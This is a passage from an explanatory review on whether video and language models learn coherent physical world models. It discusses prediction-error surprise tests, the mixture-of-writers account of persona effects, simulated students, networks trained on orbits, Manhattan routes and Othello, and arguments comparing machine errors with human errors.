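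Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders have no compact physical state that they reuse across tasks. The evidence is strong that direction of motion isn't stored compactly, but weaker that it isn't reused, because some impossible events can be recognized without it. For example, an object that vanishes in plain view is impossible whichever way it was moving. The researchers also used probes to measure the effect of their changes, which shows that they could alter the stored direction, but doesn't show that the encoder uses it to predict what happens next.

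A world model doesn't have to resemble a physics engine. It might be fragmented, with separate representations for separate tasks. The students who caught a pendulum's ball but drew its path wrongly may have had something similar.

### Can prediction error measure surprise?

Some tests need no readout. V-JEPA 2 learns by prediction, so researchers can measure its error by comparing what it predicted with what followed. They often treat a large error as a sign of surprise, much as psychologists treat a baby's longer stare. *IntPhys 2* (2025) explains that some scenes are harder to predict than others, so researchers pair each impossible clip with a possible one that is otherwise identical. The model passes if the impossible clip produces the larger error.

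Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* to ask whether a model could learn physics from what a child sees. They trained an earlier V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. It chose correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on over 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and people scored about 96%.

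Every model Su and colleagues tested scored between 50% and 54%. The error curves for possible and impossible clips were nearly the same, so small fluctuations could decide which clip counted as more surprising. A test on which all models nearly fail can't show which training video is better, so the result doesn't show that a child's view is a poor source of physics. A child awake for ten hours a day would also see 472 hours in about seven weeks, and would push, drop and grab things as well as watch them.

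In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether latent prediction error measures surprise at all. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Of the four combinations, only stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are physically possible.

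V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the ball stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. Over the gap, this looks like surprise at an impossible event, but stopping on the platform is normal. A researcher who tested only the gap would have concluded that the model understands support. When Hristov and colleagues set a single cut-off for "impossible", it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

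Changes unrelated to physical laws also affected the error. On clips from Physion++, a follow-up to Physion, repeating a single frame usually produced a larger error than the original moving clip did, while a colour change lasting the whole clip produced a smaller one. The error therefore partly measures how hard a clip is to predict for reasons unrelated to physics.

An encoder can have relevant information even when its surprise score is poor. Hristov and colleagues trained simple readouts of V-JEPA 2's activity on the *IntPhys 2* clips, and these separated possible from impossible events 58% of the time, far below the 85% to 95% that Joseph and colleagues found on an older and simpler set. The platform experiment used one kind of simulated scene, so the error may track physical violations better in other kinds of scenes, but researchers would have to check this for each use.

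### A different strategy or a worse one?

A system can disagree with people because it is more accurate than they are. The majority vote of the human participants was probably wrong on about 21% of the Physion clips, so a perfect simulator would disagree with it there. In many of these clips, objects are on the verge of falling and a tiny change would reverse the outcome. In others, something important is hidden from view. Bear and colleagues suggest adding noise to models that receive exact positions to make their answers more like people's, but this could also make the models less accurate on such clips.

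When V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed, people were right more often. If the model's majority vote scored about 73% and people's about 79%, then only people were right on about 16% of all clips, and only the model was right on about 10%. On the clips that most people got wrong, V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%, which is higher than people's 30.7% but about the same as chance.

The results for individual scenarios suggest that V-JEPA 2 and its readouts handle attached objects better than people do and chains of dominoes worse. An overall score hides these differences, which apply only to scenes like those the readouts trained on. On Physion++, which varies properties such as friction and elasticity, V-JEPA 2 still scored 70.4%, but its disagreement with people rose to 50.1%. Li and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only, because both the procedure and the clips differed.

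## Is a language model's inconsistency a mixture of many people's beliefs?

Video models learn how objects move from recordings, but language models learn it mainly from what people have written, and people disagree. According to the mixture account, a language model's answers conflict because they draw on the beliefs of different writers.

### How a mixture would work

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer what kind of person probably wrote the text so far and use this to predict what comes next. In one of his examples, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat was a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the two to fall at the same rate. If Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect.

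The account can be written as a formula, with a sum over types of writer:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(writer type | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, writer type)

Suppose there are only two types of writer. Newtonian writers say the ball goes straight 95% of the time, and impetus writers say so 10% of the time. If a prompt makes a Newtonian writer 60% likely, the model will answer "straight" 61% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10). If textbook wording raises that probability to 90%, the model will answer "straight" 86.5% of the time, even though neither type of writer's beliefs have changed.

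Each answer should also affect the next one. If the model first answers "curved", Bayes' rule raises the probability of an impetus writer from 40% to about 92%. The model should then answer "curved" to a similar question in the same conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 39% in a new one.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they conflicted. He trained a small network on the documents without labelling their authors. The network then produced new documents, of which 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A probe of the network's activity partway through a document identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for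 the first type, 89% of its statements came from that type's beliefs.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a similar view, in which a model maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues. The paper compares this to a game of Twenty Questions that ends with the model naming an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, which suggests that it never chose one at the start.

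### Two classes with the same average

A language model's average score can't show whether its inconsistency is a mixture of many people's beliefs. Bao and Redish address the same problem in students in *Model Analysis*. Two classes could each average 70% on ten questions with the same underlying physics, but for different reasons. In one class, 70% of the students always use Newton's laws and 30% always use impetus. In the other, every student uses Newton's laws on seven questions and impetus on three.

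Bao and Redish's method separates them in three steps:

1. For each student, find the share of answers based on each way of reasoning, and take the square roots. A Newtonian gets (1, 0), an impetus student gets (0, 1), and a student in the second class gets (√0.7, √0.3).
2. Multiply every pair of these numbers to make a 2 × 2 table, called a density matrix. Its diagonal terms are the original shares. Its off-diagonal term is the product of the two square roots, which is 0 for anyone who always reasons the same way and √0.7 × √0.3 = √0.21, or about 0.46, for a student in the second class.
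3. Average the tables over the class. In the first class, the diagonal terms are 0.7 × 1 and 0.3 × 1, and the off-diagonal term is 0. In the second, all the students have the same table, so the average is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.46.

Bao and Redish applied this to the Maryland students' answers to five FCI questions. The mistaken belief was that a moving object always has a force in its direction of motion.

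| Class | Newtonian share | Mistaken share | Off-diagonal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, each student consistent | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Invented, each student mixed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Traditional course, before | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Traditional course, after | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Course with group tutorials, after | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Bao and Redish conclude that most students were inconsistent after the traditional course. But the off-diagonal term was 0.25, and it would have been about 0.48 if every student had divided their answers in the class's proportions. The difference suggests that some students switched between the two ideas while others mostly kept to one.

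Researchers can apply the method to a language model by treating each separate conversation as a student. If the mixture account is right and the writers are consistent, the conversations should resemble the first invented class.

### What the account predicts

The mixture account makes three predictions:

- Answers within a conversation should fit one set of beliefs.
- Answers in separate conversations should vary, because each can draw on a different writer.
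- A change of persona or wording should shift the answers to all related questions together.

Consistency within a conversation is weak evidence if the model could be copying its earlier answers. A better test uses questions on which the same belief leads to answers that look different, such as a curved path for the tube and an upward arrow for the coin.

The effect of wording is also ambiguous, because wording affects individual people. Bao and Redish describe a study in which engineering students compared the forces on an object moving vertically at constant speed. 90% answered correctly when the object was a metal sphere on a platform, and 54% when it was a lift. A language model could show the same difference because the wording suggests a different writer or brings a different piece of knowledge into use. Wording effects support the mixture account only if the wording of one question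 also affects the answers to later questions.

### Changing the persona

Early results supported the idea that prompts can shift the mixture's weights. Andreas describes a 2022 study of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. Models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included facts about the test questions.

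Personas made no statistically significant difference to ChatGPT's FCI scores in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (Kieser et al., 2023). ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, averaged about 24 out of 30 both when asked to answer as a tenth-grade pupil and when asked to answer as an engineering student, and 25 with no role.

Telling ChatGPT to answer as someone with a particular misconception had a much larger effect, but not always a realistic one. When told to answer as someone who believes that the stronger object exerts the larger force, ChatGPT got almost every question on the test wrong, whereas a student with that belief should mainly miss the questions about Newton's third law.

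When asked to answer as someone with the impetus belief, ChatGPT (GPT-4) chose a curved path for a ball swung in a circle on a string that breaks, then explained that the correct path is straight. A teacher could describe a student's mistake in the same way, so the response shows that GPT-4 had information about the belief, but not that it could reason consistently from it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that expert personas lowered accuracy on the general exam MMLU in all four subject categories. If a persona simply gave more weight to expert writers, it should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. The study suggests that the persona may shift models toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

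*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that averages greatly understate the roles' effects, because a persona can improve some answers and worsen others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

### Do errors come in groups?

The ChatGPT study also allows a rough test of whether errors cluster. With no persona, ChatGPT answered the FCI 14 times. It always got 19 questions right and one wrong, and its answers to the other ten varied. If some attempts drew on writers who were strong in physics and others on writers who were weak in it, mistakes would cluster in the weak attempts, so total scores would vary more than if mistakes were unrelated.

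If mistakes on different questions were unrelated, the variance of the total score would equal the sum of the ten questions' variances. That sum is 2.11, a standard deviation of about 1.45. The actual standard deviation was smaller, at 1.27, so there is no sign of clustering. However, 14 attempts are too few to rule it out, and this test would not detect a mixture of writers who make different mistakes but get similar scores. The test also assumes that ChatGPT answered each set of questions in a single conversation.

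*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found some grouping in a different setting. Models reasoned about an unknown fact, such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and then estimated its probability. The researchers sampled five pieces of reasoning for each situation. Estimates that followed the same reasoning were more alike than estimates that followed different reasoning.

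This fits the prediction that answers agree more within a conversation than between conversations. But it doesn't show that each piece of reasoning came from a different type of writer, because one person who reasons about the same evidence on five occasions could also reach five conclusions.

Consistency also depends on the subject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how stable 12 models' beliefs were across related beliefs. The median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the medical uses of treatments. Even among beliefs to which a model assigned equal probability, the less stable ones usually changed more when a user repeatedly challenged them. The mixture account would predict the higher score for cities, since writers probably agree more about where cities are than about what treats a disease. But models may also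 have learned geography better.

### Simulated students

A model that takes on a student's belief should respond to corrections as that student would. This matters because, as *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) explains, two belief states can produce the same answer now but different responses to new evidence.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this with seven models that played students who had made a mathematical mistake. For example, a student might calculate 82 − 25 as 63 by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one. Feedback about borrowing from the tens column addresses that mistake, while feedback about some other mistake, or just "That's wrong, try again," doesn't.

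Do and colleagues measured how often the model switched to the correct answer after targeted feedback (*F*ₜ), feedback about a different misconception (*F*ₘ) and generic feedback (*F*g). They combined these into a Selective Flip Score:

SFS = *F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*g)

A student who changes only when the feedback addresses the misconception would score 1. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14 with prompting alone. Some models could first write a coherent explanation based on the misconception, but they abandoned the misconception after any correction. They seem to have solved the problem again using their own knowledge of mathematics.

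This suggests that the simulated student was not a separate set of beliefs that controlled the model's answers. A defender of the mixture account could reply that in written lessons, a pupil who makes a mistake usually gets the answer right after the teacher's next remark, so the model would be imitating typical dialogues instead of a stubborn student. Do and colleagues also assume that a real student would resist a vague correction, but some students might check their work and find the mistake.

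Further training raised one model's score by 0.555, so training could reduce the failure. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on algebra mistakes. One mistake was to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 5*x* = 2(*x* + 3) into 5*x* = 2*x* + 3 and gives *x* = 1 instead of 2. Models that learned a single misconception also applied it to problems where it didn't belong, unless the training data included correct solutions. Models that learned ten misconceptions together could reproduce each one and still solve problems correctly.

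One network can therefore contain several incompatible ways of solving a problem, as the mixture account requires. But the models learned from worked solutions that showed where each mistake occurred. When Liu and colleagues trained them only on wrong final answers, the models didn't acquire the misconceptions, however much data they had. So text that states only a wrong answer may teach a model little about the reasoning behind it.

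Even when simulated students get realistic scores, they may choose unrealistic wrong answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated and real maths students had the same most common wrong answer on only about 31–47% of questions, modestly above chance. Models weaker at maths mostly produced better simulations. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this difficulty the "competence paradox", in which a capable model's own reasoning tends to override an instruction to act as a learner with limited knowledge.

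### Objections to the mixture account

Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers train most chatbots further to make them helpful and accurate. This further training might give one type of writer, a knowledgeable assistant, so much weight that the others hardly matter. The mixture would then explain little of the remaining inconsistency.

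Some evidence fits this objection. ChatGPT scored similarly on the FCI whether it answered as a pupil, an engineer or itself. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) also found that different models invented wrong answers that resembled each other but were generally unlike those people wrote. Neither result shows that further training caused the narrowing. To test that, researchers would need to compare a base model with its later versions on the same questions.

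A model can also make mistakes that don't reflect any writer's beliefs. For example, GPT-5.2 failed one question mainly because of the word "comoving", and there is no reason to think that a group of writers held the corresponding belief. The mixture account is testable only if it specifies the types of writer in advance, because adding a new type for every such mistake would let it explain any pattern of answers.

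The mixture account also doesn't easily explain contradictions within a single answer. Andreas quotes a passage in which GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she always made it for them as a child. He attributes such errors to the model's failure to infer or maintain a coherent author. But some authors, like the third type in his encyclopedia, contradict themselves, so a contradiction doesn't rule out a mixture.

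This problem is worse if diSessa is right that naive physics consists of many small elements, because a model that perfectly imitated one student would then look fragmented too. The mixture account makes much clearer predictions if each writer is consistent, though it doesn't require this.

### Telling a mixture from fragments

A better test would use many conversations, each with the same ten questions about motion in random order. Suppose 70% of the answers are Newtonian and 30% fit the impetus belief. The table shows the expected results if the model draws on one consistent writer per conversation, if it has fragments that always apply to the same questions, or if it chooses between the two beliefs at random for each answer.

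| Result | Mixture of consistent writers | Fragments | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal term of the density matrix | 0 | 0.46 | about 0.42 |
| Two answers to the same question in separate conversations fit the same belief | 58% | 100% | 58% |
| Answers to two different questions in one conversation fit the same belief | 100% | 53% | 58% |

The density matrix can identify a mixture of consistent writers, but it barely distinguishes fragments from random choice. To tell those two apart, researchers need to repeat each question in new conversations. They also have to sample the model's answers with some randomness, because a mixture would otherwise give the same answer every time.

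The same data could reveal a mixture of writers who are each inconsistent. Answers within a conversation would then conflict, but the pattern of answers would vary between conversations, and the same patterns would recur. One writer might use impetus to answer questions about tubes, and another might use it for tossed coins. A single fragmented model would show roughly the same pattern in every conversation.

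Researchers could also repeat Andreas's encyclopedia test on a real language model. They could train a probe on the model's activity after it answers the tube question, and see whether the probe predicts an upward force on the coin. If altering that activity changed the model's answers about tubes, coins and balls on strings all together, that would be strong evidence that the model represents a type of writer. If each answer changed only when researchers altered a different part of the activity, fragments would be the better explanation.

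## Do networks trained on simple simulated worlds learn one law or many rules?

It is hard to say what a large language model is missing, because nobody can write down everything a correct model of the real world would contain. In a small simulated world, researchers choose the law that governs every object's motion and know the true state at every moment, so they can measure whether a network has learned that law, part of it, or a different rule that also predicts well.

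Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built such a world from planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a special point inside the ellipse. He could predict where a planet would be but not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, in which two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

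*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A network could learn to predict orbits as Kepler did, without learning anything like this law.

### From orbits to forces

The experiment had four steps:

1. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals.
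2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.
3. They fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset, so that it gave the force on a planet instead of its position. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces.
4. They fine-tuned it again on the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its answers.

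The network predicted positions very well. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from always predicting that the planet stays where it is. But it predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues ran the formula search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies, and got a different law each time.

| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's predictions |
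|---|---|
| True law | *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | *F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so they predict the same force on a planet whether it is close to its star or far away. The search can find the right law, since it recovered Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

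They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, so the different formulas don't show that the network used, say, one law for heavy stars and another for light ones, as a fragmented world model might. If the network's predictions followed no simple law, the search could also have fit a different chance pattern in each sample. The experiment is strong evidence that the fine-tuned network did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had several laws of its own.

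### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A small dataset is compatible with many rules, so a network's predictions for new cases depend on its inductive bias, the assumptions it brings to the data. If the network has learned a world model, it should make the same predictions for two inputs that lead to the same state of that world.

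The probe gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples. It then records the copy's predictions for new inputs, and repeats the process with 100 different sets of labels. There are two measures:

- **Respecting state** is how often two inputs that lead to the same state get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing state** is 1 minus how often two inputs that lead to different states get the same prediction.

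Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and moves left (L) or right (R). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. The table shows invented predictions from a network that uses only the last move.

| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | R | RRL | RR | RRRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
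| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R and RRL get the same prediction in two of the four rounds, and so do RR and RRRL, so the network scores 0.5 for respecting state. Four pairs of inputs end at different positions. Two of them get the same prediction in every round and two in half the rounds, an average of 75%, so the network scores 0.25 for distinguishing state.

A network that tracked the position would score 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second, which is the maximum because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would give the last-move network 0 and 0.5. Both measures are necessary, because a network that made the same prediction for every input would score perfectly on the first without distinguishing any positions.

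For the orbits, the outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, rather than 0s and 1s. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### A line and a board game

The probe's other tests used a line with up to five positions and the board game Othello. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it traps. The networks were trained only on lists of moves. Their top prediction for the next move was always legal on the five-position line and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello.

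The table shows the rescaled scores for the transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. The untrained transformer had no training on games or walks before the labelled examples.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
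| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer does no better than the untrained one on either Othello measure, but training did teach it something useful about the board. When both learned to report which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Vafa and colleagues report that probe scores correlate with success on such tasks across networks, but in this comparison the relationship is reversed. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about the board.

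The networks may have grouped states by which moves were legal next. The three middle positions on the five-position line allow the same moves, and two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the legal moves right. Such a network has a coarse model of the game that keeps the differences that matter for the next move and loses many others.

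### Kepler's model or Newton's?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a separate word. Each word began as a list of random numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

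The network learned the bins' locations only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read each bin's location from its list of numbers and got an *R*² of about 0.86. Because the bins span 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, the typical error is about 11 times that distance. A network with such a poor map would struggle to calculate *r*, let alone 1/*r*². However, the probe examined only the first stage of the network, and later stages must have represented positions more precisely to predict orbits so well. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store the map in a form a linear probe can't read.

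They then gave new networks exact coordinates. At first, small errors built up because each predicted position was used to predict the next, and the predicted planet could fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the networks to correct such errors. With this change, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

The networks' representations then depended on their context window, the number of past positions they could use. With a window of 100, a probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With a window of two, a probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

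Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because they show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction. If **r** is the current position, **r**′ the previous one and **a** the acceleration, the next position after a short time Δ*t* is approximately

2**r** − **r**′ + **a**(Δ*t*)²

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. In units where gravity accelerates it inward at 1, and with Δ*t* = 0.2, the formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

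A Keplerian model instead works out the planet's ellipse, which takes only three positions if the sun's location is known. Kepler's second law, that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then gives the planet's position at any later moment. This model is coherent because the same rules cover every orbit in the data and never contradict each other. But it contains no forces, so it can't predict what the planet would do if the sun vanished. Newton's laws predict that the planet would continue in a straight line, like the ball leaving the C-shaped tube.

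A network can therefore fail a test about forces and still have a single, accurate model of orbits. It may even predict better without forces. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, longer windows gave lower errors. They attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

They did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian network would apply the law to a new task. They also used the same star mass in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Any network that accurately predicts a third position from two others has to compute something equivalent to acceleration. A linear probe could recover the horizontal and vertical components of the force just by combining the three positions. Recovering the size of the force is stronger evidence, because the size is not a linear combination of those positions.

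### Could fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they left the networks' weights unchanged, linear probes could recover the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, even for systems outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. In their repeat of the orbit experiment, the fine-tuned network relied on constants such as mass and discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance.

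Both groups could be right, because a network might contain information about the force but not use it when learning a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks can use it this way. A scientist who wants to apply a network to new problems needs one that can.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six untrained networks, with random weights, passed the threshold that the same researchers had previously used. Internò and colleagues include control tests for this reason. They also found that fine-tuning can produce accurate answers even when the original network failed to learn the physics, as happened with a simulated supernova.

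### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the same question earlier in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

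A network can make good next-step predictions with a poor model of its world. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore checked whether each network allowed the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The shortest-route network passed for 10% of the places tested and the random-walk network for 50%. The test is strict because it sampled 30 onward journeys in each case and counted a single disagreement as failure. If disagreements were independent, a network whose answers differed on only 2.3% of journeys would fail half the time.

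The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets that ran in impossible directions or would need flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one. But the network need not contain any fixed map, so the drawing shows only that its routes don't fit a sensible one.

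Detours had a larger practical effect. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one, the proportion of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so about a third of the journeys would have included a detour, and nearly all of those seem to have failed. The random-walk network's routes were still valid 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

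The difference probably comes from the training data. A network trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa similarly says that random Othello players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games show the full range of possible moves.

Later work has improved the shortest-route result only slightly. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several turns ahead and to keep their internal activity consistent with the actual route. With 1% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. The score for recognising the same place rose from about 11% to 14%.

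### Does an Othello network represent the board?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to make legal moves from lists of moves in random games, without being given the rules or the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity, and that changing this activity changed its moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the representation, which had seemed complicated, is simple if probes classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty.

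The changed moves are better evidence than a successful probe alone. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models trained on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

In 2024, researchers argued instead that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. One such rule might be that a certain square changes colour when a player has just moved at one end of its row. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this work as evidence that the network's world model is fragmented.

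The two views are compatible if the network combines the rules to work out the board and then uses the result to choose a move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this second part, in which the network updates its model of the board and then predicts legal moves from it. Similarly, many of diSessa's small knowledge elements could together produce a stable answer in people. The important test is whether the rules still give the right board in unusual positions.

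Whether a network trained on Othello has a coherent model of the board depends heavily on its training games. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks allowed the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. A network trained on random games passed 98% of the time, while one trained on championship games almost never passed. With a 10% chance of a detour at each move, the first still completed 97% of games legally and the second only 5%.

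### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a general model of the world that produced the data, but they don't show that large language models lack such a model. A language model's training text includes Newton's law itself, along with explanations and worked examples, whereas the orbit network was trained only on coordinates. The text is also much more varied than a set of shortest taxi routes, and more varied training data helped both the Manhattan and Othello networks.

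Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models that were current in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. It had to predict the values at the other positions, without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

The cause of a poor result is unclear, because the task doesn't always require a law. In the paper's example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5%, so the force changes by about 11%. A model could do well there by drawing a smooth curve through the ten known values. A model that knows Newton's law might therefore do poorly because it has difficulty producing hundreds of numbers in a row.

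The 2024 study also tested eight language models, which are now old too, on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it judged all five further statements the same way under both sets in only 21% of cases. It would get this score even with a correct model of the seating if it made independent errors on about 16% of its judgements.

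Researchers still disagree about what such results mean for large models. *Large Language Models* (2024), which proposes a framework for using these models in economics, calls the evidence that they learn world models "at best mixed". *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that there is no agreed test for a world model and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. Nobody has yet run the full inductive bias probe on a frontier language model. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the commercial models, and repeating the test on many datasets would have been expensive.

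## Do human errors excuse a model's errors?

There is no agreed test for a world model, so critics often treat a system's wrong answers as evidence that it lacks one. The parity argument replies that machines deserve the same treatment as people:

1. Adults give wrong and inconsistent answers to questions about motion.
2. These answers alone don't show that adults have no world model.
3. The same kind of evidence should count in the same way for a machine, unless there is a relevant difference between machines and people.
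4. So wrong and inconsistent answers alone don't show that a machine has no world model.

Failure doesn't prove that a system lacks a world model, but it isn't evidence that the system has one either. A program that answered the tube problem by tossing a coin would also be inconsistent, and we could use the same argument to excuse its errors just as well. To credit either the program or a language model with a world model, we would need to see a success that is hard to explain without one.

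Failure can still count as evidence against a world model. In an early version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf describe both successes and failures as "only defeasible evidence", meaning that further evidence can outweigh them.

### Comparing machines with imaginary people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, warns against a bias he calls anthropofabulation. Someone with this bias defines a mental ability by the way people show it and exaggerates how good people are at it. Some psychologists, for example, tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap, but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. If you assume human thinking doesn't depend on such support, you may not notice the comparison is unfair.

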